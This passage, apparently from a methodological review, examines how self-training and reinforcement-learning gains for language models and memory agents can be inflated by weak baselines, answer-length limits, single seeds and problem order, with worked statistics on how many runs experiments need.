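| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |
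| OpenThinker | Solutions from a stronger model | 18.2 | 18.7 | 11.2 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3 either. Open-RS, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR all started from the same small model, which had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. Of the reinforcement-learning projects that started from that model, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

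Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without that preparation, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR and Oat-Zero still showed large gains on MATH-500 when compared with the higher starting score of 64.3. A low baseline therefore inflates the measured gain from this kind of training but doesn't account for all of it.

Their gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, an exam written after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Some of the difference may be due to difficulty, since the untrained model scored 20.7 percent on the 2024 exam and 8.7 percent on the 2025 one. Gains were still possible on the harder exam, where Open Reasoner Zero rose from zero to 15.7 percent.

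### When the model already suits the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked why such weak signals work for some models and not for others. Their answer is "model–task alignment", which they measure by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

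When 2 out of 8 answers are correct, a single attempt succeeds 25 percent of the time, but pass@4 is 79 percent. A high pass@*k* means that the model already writes the right solution in some of its attempts, and training only has to make it more frequent.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards. By this measure, MATH-500 suits Qwen but not Llama. The Operation problems, which come from a test designed to require little prior knowledge, also suit Qwen, but the SynLogic puzzles do not.

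| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| Correct answer | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 |
| Readable answer | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 |

The majority-vote row matters most for self-training. Training on Qwen's own majority vote improved its MATH-500 score almost as much as training on the answer key. On SynLogic, the majority vote added only 1.3 points, while the answer key added 41.1. An experimenter who tests a self-training method only on tasks like MATH-500 could conclude that the method doesn't need an answer key.

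Memorised test problems are another possible explanation. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2 percent of cases. It never did so for the Operation problems, yet random rewards still added 26 points there. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation isn't necessary for the effect.

Their MATH-500 results have the same flaw as those in the audited papers. *A Sober Look* reports 64.6 percent for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, compared with their 40.8, and that is higher than their final scores for both random and readable-answer rewards. Some of what they call alignment may therefore be recovery from a bad setup. This is less likely on SynLogic, because training with the readable-answer reward produced no gain there, while training with the correct-answer reward produced a large one.

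It is still unclear why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the way GRPO, the training algorithm, limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limits are 20 percent either way, a token with probability 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. The limits then restrict only random decreases, so whatever the model already tends to write becomes more common. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same drift in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO came to favour the option that was more likely at the start and a simpler algorithm did not.

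In this case the favoured habit was writing out Python code without running it. The untrained 7B model did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were 60.9 percent accurate, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. If the model had written code every time with the same accuracy, it would have gained 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards added. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the cause as an open question. It cites one study that attributes the effect to memorised test problems and another that finds the bias in GRPO too small to matter.

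### When identical settings mislead

Scoring iteration zero and every later version under the same settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because training can change which settings suit the model. Xu and colleagues found this problem with the limit on answer length. The model in their distillation arm learned its teacher's wordy style along with its mathematics. The share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 percent, and the grader counted those answers as wrong. This made distillation look like the most harmful arm in the count of gained and lost problems, although it had improved the model most.

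For example, suppose the model gets 80 percent of its finished answers right on a problem, both before and after training. Its measured solve rate is 67 percent if 16.5 percent of answers are cut off, but 28 percent if 65.3 percent are cut off, which is well below the 41 percent at which the problem is marked as lost in the ledger.

The bias goes the other way when the untrained model rambles, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, who allowed 3,072 tokens per answer. In either case, experimenters can detect the problem with no extra effort by recording the share of cut-off answers for each version. Fixing it is harder. Xu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens on the AIME problems, and the distilled models still hit the limit in 36 to 46 percent of their answers. Dropping the unfinished answers would introduce a new bias, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions. The experimenter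 has to raise the limit until few answers reach it in any arm.

Temperature poses a similar problem. In *A Sober Look*, changing it moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for each model. In a self-training experiment, researchers should tune it on the development set and try as many temperatures for iteration zero as for the final version.

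### A ladder of baselines

A series of increasingly demanding baselines can separate these explanations, which a single starting score can't do. The table applies such a series to the two main papers in the audit. Each figure is the MATH-500 gain that remains over each baseline for the model trained on correct answers. The 7B model learned from a full set of problems and the 1.5B model from a single problem.

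| Baseline | What a gain over it shows | 7B model (Shao) | 1.5B model (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default settings | The score rose, for whatever reason | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| Untrained, best prompt tried | Training did more than a free change of prompt | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Untrained, same computation per problem | Training did more than extra attempts or longer answers | Not reported | Not reported |
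| Trained to give readable answers | Correctness in the reward mattered | 15.3 | 7.4 |
| Trained on random rewards | The reward mattered, not just the act of training | 7.7 | Not reported |

For the 1.5B model, the best prompt contained the sail problem and the model's own solution to it. With the same prompt, the larger 7B model scored 75.4 percent, compared with 79.2 percent after training on that problem. On three of six benchmarks, the prompt worked better than training. In both columns, the gain over the strongest reported baseline is still more than 7 points. That is only about a quarter of the headline gain for the 7B model and a fifth for the 1.5B model, but it is evidence that correct rewards taught the models something that prompts and format training did not.

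If the trained model writes answers three times as long, the missing row should give the untrained model three attempts and a majority vote. An arm trained on majority votes is best compared with the untrained model's own majority vote, since such training may only teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report a related comparison that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. For s1.1-7B, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, the lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points with more attempts. DeepScaleR did improve, but on this exam it did so almost entirely by solving more reliably the problems its starting model could already solve in a few tries.

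The last two baselines are just as easy to build for loops that fine-tune on filtered solutions. One arm keeps any solution with a readable answer, the other keeps solutions at random, and both keep as many as the main arm. Both also need the main arm's training algorithm, because Oertell and colleagues showed that the algorithm can change a model even when the reward contains no information. A memory agent can be compared with one that has a fixed note about the answer format.

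### Whether eliciting an existing ability counts

One could object that none of this matters to someone who uses the model, because a model that scores 79 percent is more useful than one that scores 49, whether training taught it mathematics or taught it to finish its answers. Training may also bring out more than a prompt can. The 1.5B model scored 59.0 percent with the sail problem in its prompt and 72.8 percent after training on that problem. Shao and colleagues suspect that prompts generally bring out only some of the behaviours that training can.

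This is a good defence of the methods, but not of the baselines. Chandak and colleagues ask only that training beat what a better prompt achieves without training, and a practical user would ask the same. The difference between eliciting and learning also matters more when the loop repeats, because a model can learn to box its answers only once. In Wang and colleagues' run, nearly nine tenths of the gain came in the first 60 of 1,860 steps, and anyone extrapolating from those steps would have expected far more improvement than followed.

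## Repeated runs: what changes when only the seed changes

A fair starting score lets researchers measure how much one trained model has gained. To find out whether the method would produce the same gain again, they have to repeat the loop with new seeds, because every run depends on random choices, such as which solutions the model generates and the order of the problems.

### What each kind of repetition shows

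The word-problem experiment has three kinds of seed, but only the training and order seeds can change the model itself. The training seed affects the starting values of any added weights and the solutions the model samples for training. A memory agent has no weights to train, but its sampled attempts and the judge model's verdicts on them vary in the same way.

| What the researcher repeats | What can change | What the results describe |
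|---|---|---|
| The test, on one trained model | The answers at test time | That model's ability on these problems |
| The whole run, with new training seeds | Also the starting values and the training material | The method, with this order of problems |
| The whole run, with new training and order seeds | Also the order of the problems | The method, on this stream of problems |

Retesting one trained model gives no information about the reliability of the method that produced it. With *R* runs, *K* passes through the test for each run, and a fixed set of test problems,

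variance of an arm's average score = *σ*²_run/*R* + *σ*²_test/(*R* × *K*)

Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs, and 5 points between passes through the test by the same trained model. Testing a single run 100 times gives a mean score with a standard error of 3.04 points, almost all of it from training. Testing each of ten runs ten times takes the same number of tests and reduces the standard error to 1.07 points.

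All the runs are tested on the same held-out problems, so adding more runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of problems. Accounting for that error requires the methods for paired and clustered comparisons described earlier.

### Twenty tests of the same model

To measure how much chance affects scores at test time, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion weights, and the tests were MATH-500 and two competition tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). One model's score could vary by as much as 15 points on AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, and 13 points on AMC, where each is worth 2.5.

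The paper calls a spread of 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but one answer to each of 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. The figures above that limit therefore make more sense as ranges.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also point out that several further-trained models had AIME 2024 scores within the range of their common starting model's scores. This is a good reason to distrust a single test, but it doesn't show that none of the models improved. An average of ten tests has about a third of one test's error, and DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points held up when the researchers averaged scores.

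They recommend at least ten passes on small tests. Published evaluations range from one answer per problem for some models to 64 for DeepSeek's. On 30 problems, ten passes reduce the largest possible standard deviation from 9.1 points to 2.9, and 64 passes reduce it to 1.1. Repeated passes measure only the model already trained, so twenty tests of Open-RS1 can't show whether training it again would give an equally good model.

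### Repeating the training

Xu and colleagues repeated the training itself, running STaR and majority-vote fine-tuning with two more seeds on the mid-difficulty problems. They scored those extra runs on a subsample of 175. On AIME, they ran majority voting and distillation three times each.

| Arm | Test problems | Change in accuracy for each seed (points) | Problems lost per problem gained |
|---|---|---|---|
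| STaR | Mid-difficulty | Between +5.6 and +6.9 on all three | 0.70, 0.74, 0.45 |
| Majority vote | Mid-difficulty | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 | 0.55, 1.53, 1.33 |
| Majority vote | AIME | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | Too few losses to compare |
| Distillation | AIME | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | Too few losses to compare |

The second and third seeds reversed two impressions left by the first, that majority voting was a modest success and that it did less damage than STaR. Luck at test time can't explain the reversal. With 128 answers to each problem, it contributes only about half a point to the error in each change, while the standard deviation between the three majority-vote runs is 3.5 points.

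Problems from the same run are affected by the same random variation, so pooling the problems gained and lost in several runs into one test wrongly treats them as independent evidence. For the two later seeds, pooling gives a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between STaR and majority voting. Xu and colleagues calculated this figure but refused to rely on it for this reason. Welch's *t*-test, which treats each run's change in accuracy as one observation and allows for the arms' unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for all three seeds. STaR's advantage is probably real, but three runs per arm aren't enough to establish it.

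Three runs are also too few to show whether majority voting helps or hurts. Its average change on the mid-difficulty problems is 0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −9 to +9. STaR's results vary little between runs, and its entire interval is above 4 points.

The three reinforcement-learning runs on AIME, described earlier, broke down at different rounds. Because all three failed, Xu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the configuration and only its timing to the seed. The problem did not show in the training signal. In the run that broke down after two updates, the share of correct majority votes rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent between the first and second updates, and the votes became more unanimous, while the share of test answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent. The same method did not break down in a run on the mid-difficulty problems, so a successful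 trial on one set of problems is weak evidence of stability on another.

### Large and small spreads

Results from some self-training methods vary much less between seeds. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a small Gemma model write its own questions and answers from topic names such as "abstract algebra". A student copy of the model then learned to imitate a teacher copy that was given the answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score rose from 37.5 percent to an average of 47.7 percent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all their tests with this model.

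The design probably reduces variation between seeds. The teacher's weights are a running average over roughly the last 20 updates of the student, and Sick and colleagues evaluate this averaged model, so one unlucky batch has little effect. Without the averaging, the MMLU score rose by only 0.6 points. The multiple-choice scores also involve no random sampling when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

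Close agreement between runs can still give too much confidence in a gain. On GPQA, a test of 198 difficult science questions, the average gain across three runs was 4.0 points, or about eight questions, with a standard deviation of 1.0. All three runs used the same questions, so their results could agree even if those questions just happened to suit the method.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a contrasting example from conventional fine-tuning, without a self-training loop. Three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on Greek reasoning problems. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference the researchers had attributed to better data or training recipes, so they withdrew five conclusions.

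The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its responses, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, so formatting failures may explain some of its lower score. Other measurements barely changed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, with a typical length between 132 and 152 words. Whether three runs are enough therefore depends on the measurement.

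### How many runs an experiment needs

The number of runs follows from the spread between them. If each of two arms has *n* runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For an 80 percent chance of a significant two-sided result at the 5 percent level, the true gain *Δ* must be about 2.8 standard errors, as in the calculation for test problems. Solving *Δ* = 2.8*σ*√(2/*n*) for *n* gives

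*n* ≈ 15.7 × (*σ*/*Δ*)² runs per arm

With a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes 16 runs per arm to detect a 3-point gain and 4 to detect a 6-point gain. The table lists the formula's results for the spreads measured above.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per arm for a 3-point gain | Runs per arm for a 6-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and colleagues, largest value | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
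| Xu and colleagues, majority vote on AIME | 2.4 | 11 | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues, majority vote on mid-difficulty problems | 3.5 | 22 | 6 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 | 34 | 9 |

The formula gives slightly too few runs because it assumes the standard deviation is known. When the researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, four runs per arm give only about a 65 percent chance of detecting the 6-point gain, and five give 79 percent.

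A comparison with the frozen control needs fewer runs. The control isn't trained, so its score doesn't vary with the training seed, and if the researcher measures it precisely, only the trained arm contributes to the error. The factor then falls from 15.7 to about 7.8, so she needs 8 runs instead of 16. That is enough to test whether self-training helps at all, but testing whether it works better than another kind of training takes the full number of runs in both arms.

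Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true value when the estimate from three runs is 4.4. Detecting a 6-point gain would take 3 runs per arm at the lower limit and more than 300 at the upper. With five runs instead of three, the upper limit falls from about 6.3 times the estimate to 2.9 times. Combining several arms would also narrow the interval, but only if they have similar spreads, and STaR and majority voting clearly did not.

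The formula also fits badly when most runs succeed and a few fail completely. If a method fails in one run out of three, three runs have a 30 percent chance of all succeeding, and it takes eight runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. For a method that sometimes fails completely, the number of failed runs is more informative than the average score.

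In a loop, the spread that matters is the spread at the final round. Suppose again that each round adds an independent chance effect with a standard deviation of 3 points, which later rounds keep, and that the method really gains 1 point per round. After five rounds, the standard deviation is 6.7 points and the gain is 5, so the experiment needs 29 runs per arm. After one round, it would need 142. Longer runs help in this case because the gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows with its square root. If the gain levels off, further rounds add only noise.

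### Matching seeds across arms

Two arms that share a seed may share some luck. If both meet the same awkward sequence of problems, subtracting one score from the other cancels part of its effect. With a correlation of *r* between the scores of matched runs, the number of runs falls to

*n* ≈ 15.7 × (1 − *r*) × (*σ*/*Δ*)²

so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 16 runs per arm to 8.

The correlation may be close to zero, though, because matched runs soon diverge. Suppose the self-training arm and the teacher-trained arm start with identical weights and seeds. They learn from different solutions in round one, so their weights then differ. In round two, the same random number can select a different word in each arm because the two models give the possible words different probabilities. If the filter keeps 80 solutions in one arm and 95 in the other, the shuffled sequences can't match either,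 even with the same seed.

Matching is most useful for choices that don't depend on the model. The order of the stream is the best example, since the experimenter can fix it before the first round and use it in every arm. Matching the starting weights also takes no extra work. It is safer to plan the number of runs as if *r* were zero, since any positive correlation will then make the comparison more precise than planned.

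A matched analysis has a small disadvantage. With four runs per arm, an unmatched *t*-test requires a difference of 2.4 estimated standard errors for significance, while a matched one requires 3.2 because it uses only four differences. The researcher should choose between the two before seeing the scores, because picking whichever gives the smaller p-value afterwards would make a false positive more likely.

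### Testing a trend across rounds

Scores from one run are not independent, so plotting several rounds adds less evidence to a single before-and-after comparison than it seems to. The careless colleague in the earlier example reported 45, 48, 51, 53, 56 and 59 percent, although his training improved nothing. A regression line through those scores rises by 2.7 points per round, with a p-value of about 0.000003, but that p-value is calculated as if the six rounds were separate experiments.

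The remedy is to reduce each run to one number and then compare runs. For scores *y*₀ to *y*₅, the slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = [5(*y*₅ − *y*₀) + 3(*y*₄ − *y*₁) + (*y*₃ − *y*₂)]/35

Suppose the colleague makes two more runs and gets slopes of 0.3 and −0.6. The three slopes average 0.8 points per round, and a *t*-test on them gives a p-value of 0.5. To compare two arms, he would test the slopes of one arm against those of the other.

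The size of the error in the ordinary regression depends on how chance effects accumulate. If every round adds an independent chance effect that later rounds keep, slopes vary between runs about 2.6 times as much as the regression's standard error implies, because a run that drifts upward by chance tends to stay close to its own rising line. Slopes from the frozen control wouldn't reveal the problem, because that model isn't trained and so can't accumulate chance effects from training.

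A slope also describes some curves badly. A run that rises for three rounds and then falls may have a slope near zero, so the experimenter should show every run's curve alongside the test result. If she expects a rise that levels off, she can instead use the difference between the final round and iteration zero, as long as she chose the final round in advance.

The choice of when to stop training can decide whether a method appears to work. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that was given the solutions. Its average score on four competition tests started at 34.0 percent. It was 35.9 after 50 training steps and 35.3 after 100, but 32.9 after 150 and 30.9 after 250. Stopping at 50 steps would show a gain of 1.9 points, while stopping at 250 would show a loss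 of 3.1. With 120 problems and eight answers to each, part of either change could be due to chance at test time.

The headline MMLU result in *On-Policy Self-Training* uses seven rounds. Sick and colleagues also tried other lengths on the same test and got 43.1 percent after 3 rounds, 47.7 after 7, and 46.2 after both 12 and 20. The headline uses the best of these scores, so it may be slightly too high. At 12 or 20 rounds the gain would still be 8.7 points instead of 10.2, so the main result holds. The small standard deviation between seeds doesn't include any such bias, because choosing seven rounds favours all the seeds together.

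Reporting the best round of the best run means choosing both the round and the run by their scores. Three runs of five rounds give 15 scores. If the true value is the same for all of them and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will exceed the true value by 8.7 points on average. If all rounds within a run have the same error, the average excess is still 4.2 points. The experimenter can avoid this bias by reporting the average of all runs at the planned round, including the runs that failed.

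### What a seed cannot reproduce

A seed controls only the parts of a program that receive it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, used three seeds to train a model that handles images and text, and published the standard deviations. They then found that the seed had set the starting weights and other random choices in training but had not been passed to the program that shuffled the data, so the training examples were in the same order in all three runs.

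They kept the figures and labelled them as a lower bound on the full variation. One line of code corrects the fault by passing the seed to every random-number generator just before training starts. Anyone can check for the fault by saving the identifiers of the examples in the first few batches. If two runs with different order seeds begin with the same examples, the seed isn't working.

The missing variation may be smaller than it seems. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained groups of language models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. The models normally differed in both starting weights and data order, but varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. So one source of randomness is enough to make models usefully different. This doesn't show that average scores vary as much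 when only one source changes as when both do, and order could matter more in a self-training loop, where early problems affect the later training material.

Setting the seed in every part of the program still can't control how the computer rounds its sums. The tests on untrained models showed that batching and the type of processor affect this rounding. Self-training can magnify the resulting differences. One changed word may turn a correct solution into a wrong one, which the filter then discards, so the next version of the model trains on different data. Repeating a run with the same seeds on another machine can therefore give different results. A preregistered series, discussed later, includes retraining on identical data.

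Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters with different processors and memory. On AIME 2024, one model's score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Hardware may not explain all of this variation. If each score is an average of ten passes, as was usual for them on this test, random sampling alone could produce a range of several points among five clusters.

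If every self-training run uses one cluster and every comparison run uses another, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the method from any effect of the hardware. She can instead run both arms on each cluster in equal numbers, or assign runs to clusters at random. It is also best to test all the finished models on the same machine.

### Exact reproduction and statistical replication

One way to repeat an experiment is to reproduce it exactly, using the same code, data, seeds and equipment and expecting the same output. This is useful for finding bugs and checking that a published score came from the published program. But if the original run scored well by chance, an exact reproduction will get the same score.

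In a statistical replication, someone runs the method again with new seeds and checks whether the results fall within the expected spread. Individual answers and even final scores will differ. Only this kind of repetition tests the method. It can be done without deterministic software, but it requires a published record of all the original runs, because they show how much spread to expect.

| Record | For exact reproduction | For statistical replication |
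|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Every seed, and the state of each random-number generator after each round | Which seeds varied, and which the runs or arms shared |
| Data | Problem identifiers in every batch, and the solutions or notes kept in each round | How the experimenter drew the stream and the held-out problems |
| Equipment | Processor type and number, software versions, number format, batch settings | Which arms ran on which machines |
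| Versions | Weights or memory after every round | Scores for every run and round, with counts for each problem |
| Failures | The logs and the last saved version | Every run started, with the reason for any exclusion |
| Decisions | The complete configuration | The planned final round, number of runs and statistical test |

Li and colleagues report much of what the exact record should include, such as the data sampler's seed, the number format, the processor model and the versions of the main programs. Liu and Wu list their software in similar detail and also publish each seed's score on every test. With those scores, a reader can calculate a new standard deviation or match the runs differently, which a single average with an error bar would not allow.

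## Shuffled-order experiments: when problem order looks like learning

Repeating a run with new training seeds shows how much the score varies by chance in training. But if every run takes the problems in the same order, any effect of that order on the score is common to all of them. Later problems can be easier or harder than earlier ones, which makes the score rise or fall even when the system learns nothing. Order can also change what the system learns, because early problems shape the material it uses later.

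### Difficulty drift

If a system that never learns attempts 50 problems that it solves 40 percent of the time, then 50 that it solves 70 percent of the time, its success rate rises by 30 points from the first half to the second. Swapping the halves would make the rate fall by 30 points, so a system that really gained 20 points by the second half would still appear to get worse.

Shuffling all 100 problems makes the expected difficulty equal at every position, but one shuffle can still put more of the solved problems in the second half. For *N* problems and an average success rate of *p*, the gap between the two halves has a standard deviation of about

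2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

which is 10 points here. A system that learns nothing will therefore show a rise or fall of at least 10 points in about a third of shuffles. On its own, uneven difficulty would give a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck in sampling the answers would give about 9.5, so sampling accounts for about nine tenths of the variance. Averaging over four orders, with fresh answers each time, halves the standard deviation to 5 points.

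In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turn standard tests into streams of tasks for memory agents. They label their plots of success along fixed sequences "not learning curves" and advise comparing each agent only with a baseline on the same sequence.

Xiong and Tan (2026), in *EASE*, make a weak and a strong comparison of this kind. EASE is a trained model that adds, edits and deletes written skills in an agent's library. On a stream of 134 simulated household tasks, the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3-8B was 6.3 points higher on the last 70 tasks than on the first 64. Xiong and Tan call this consistent with accumulated experience, but the last 70 tasks may have been easier. In the stronger comparison, they froze a copy of the library after task 64 and ran the agent on the last 70 tasks with each version. It succeeded on 58.0 percent with the growing library and 52.1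 percent with the frozen one. A difference in task difficulty can't explain that gap, but chance could.

### Web agents on shuffled tasks

Ye and colleagues tested whether two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, still help when tasks arrive in a different order. GPT-5-mini was the agent and also wrote the memories. The researchers used WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 web tasks that involve images) and 267 customer-management software tasks from SCUBA. They told the memory writer whether each attempt had actually succeeded, whereas the original methods use a language model to judge success.

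They ran each method three times in the usual order, which follows the task numbers, and ran the same agent without memory three times. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also drew two random orders and ran each method three times in each order. They did not shuffle SCUBA.

The usual order turned out to run from easier tasks to harder ones. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at about 75 percent and fell below 40 percent after task 150. They suspect that the people who wrote the tasks started with simple ones. Rising difficulty makes a success curve fall, so it can't be mistaken for learning. But this order may help an agent with memory, which can learn from its successes on easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones.

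The table gives the average success rate over three runs, in percent.

| Benchmark | Method | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | No memory | 54.8 | – | – |
| WebArena | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena | ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena | No memory | 54.9 | – | – |
| VisualWebArena | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
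| VisualWebArena | ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

In the usual order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena was not significant (p = 0.23). With three more runs per arm, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). On the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent without memory, and Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse. On VisualWebArena, shuffling lowered Agent Workflow Memory's scores but not ReasoningBank's, so sensitivity to order depends on both the method and the tasks.

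The effect of problem order also varies within WebArena. Almost all of ReasoningBank's 6-point drop from the usual order to the shuffled ones came from three of the six task groups: the shop, the shop's administration pages and the programming site GitLab. Its success rate fell from 59.3 percent to about 46 percent on GitLab. The average barely changed on the map, forum and multi-site tasks.

The six shuffled runs per method used only two orders, which limits how far the result generalises. Scores within each order vary too little for run-to-run luck to explain the 4.5-point loss, but each order counts as only one observation when generalising to other random orders. ReasoningBank lost 5.0 points on one order and 4.1 on the other, and a *t*-test on those two numbers gives a p-value of about 0.06. Ye and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank with two other models on the first shuffled order.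 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.0 percent with ReasoningBank and 49.0 percent without memory, while gpt-oss-120b scored 37.0 percent with it and 40.6 percent without. The harm therefore isn't limited to GPT-5-mini, but these runs add no new orders.

The study gives only one set of scores for the agent without memory, so the comparison also assumes that order doesn't affect that agent. This is reasonable if every task starts from a clean website. If one task's changes to a site can carry over to the next, shuffling could change the tasks themselves. Running the agent without memory on the shuffled orders would show whether this happens.

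### More variance and smaller gains

Ye and colleagues also found that repeated runs usually differed more with memory than without it. They compared the standard deviation across three runs with and without memory, for two methods in twelve task groups. With memory, it was higher in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in 5 and the same in 2. All these runs used the usual problem order, so shuffling didn't cause the increase. Chance events early in a run that stay in memory, like the haversine trick, could explain it.

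The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation and both methods use the same twelve baseline figures. In one SCUBA group, the three runs without memory happened to give nearly identical results, which produced apparent increases in standard deviation of 600 and 429 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

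The gains from memory were also much smaller than in the original papers. ReasoningBank reported that memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 46.7 to 53.9 percent on 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3 percent without memory on the same number of tasks. They conclude that memory helps less when the agent is already strong.

Their extra experiments only partly support this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own setup, ReasoningBank added 2.0 points to a starting score of 49.0, compared with the original gain of 7.2 points from an only slightly lower starting score. With gpt-oss-120b, which started at 40.6 percent, ReasoningBank added nothing. Something else in the setup, such as the software around the model, may matter as much as the starting score.

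### Why shuffling might hurt

When Ye and colleagues read the memories, they found many that were plausible but useless. The agent could only use a browser, yet it often stored advice to use a programming interface. One task was to show something that could help with jaw grinding. The intended answer was a mouth guard from the shopping site, but the agent gave dental advice and failed. It then stored a lesson about asking patients for their medical details first.

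To prevent such lessons, they gave the memory writer the grading rules, the error messages from failed actions and a prompt that ruled out unsupported strategies. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points on the first shuffled order and 1.1 on the second, while its score on the usual order stayed about the same. Both shuffled scores were still below the score of the agent without memory.

Bad memories therefore explain part of the loss, but the study doesn't show why shuffling would make them more harmful. A random shuffle changes the order of both difficulty and topics. To find out whether difficulty is responsible, an experimenter has to sort the tasks by difficulty and compare the results of easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders.

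### Easy first or hard first

Wei and colleagues made that comparison with three memory methods. ExpRecent keeps condensed records of recent tasks, ExpRAG retrieves records of the most similar tasks, and ReMem lets the agent prune and reorganise its records as it works. The streams contained 134 household tasks from ALFWorld and 90 simulated science experiments from ScienceWorld. The table gives success rates in percent.

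| Method | ALFWorld, easy first | ALFWorld, hard first | ScienceWorld, easy first | ScienceWorld, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66 | 72 | 48 | 47 |
| ExpRAG | 77 | 87 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 91 | 94 | 63 | 68 |

All three methods did better on average with the hard tasks first. Wei and colleagues suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better to easy ones than the reverse. Only ExpRAG's differences are large compared with the noise. They are about two standard errors on each benchmark, if the two orders are treated as separate samples. The other two methods' differences are about one standard error or less. Still, the results don't support the idea that an easy-to-hard order always favours memory agents.

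The average score over a stream also can't show which order leads to more learning. Suppose a stream has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and after any 50 tasks an agent's notes become good enough to add 20 points on hard tasks, but they never help on easy ones. If the easy tasks come first, the notes help with all 50 hard tasks and the overall average rises by 10 points. If the hard tasks come first, the notes become useful only after those tasks are finished, so the average doesn't rise. The final notes are equally good in both cases, but only a separate test after the stream would show this.

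### Orders that change the ranking

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do use a separate test in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. In their benchmark, EvoPathBench, agents trade in a simulated market and then update their written notes or skills. An agent's score is the return on its starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading rules. In one experiment, the researchers gave three methods the same five learning episodes in the original order, in reverse and in a third fixed order, keeping the model settings, random seeds and test episodes the same. The table shows each method's gain over an agent that never updates.

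| Method | Original order | Reversed | Third order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | 0.48 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 1.73 |
| SkillOpt | 5.62 | −3.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SkillBoost | −0.21 | 5.89 | 0.62 | 2.10 |

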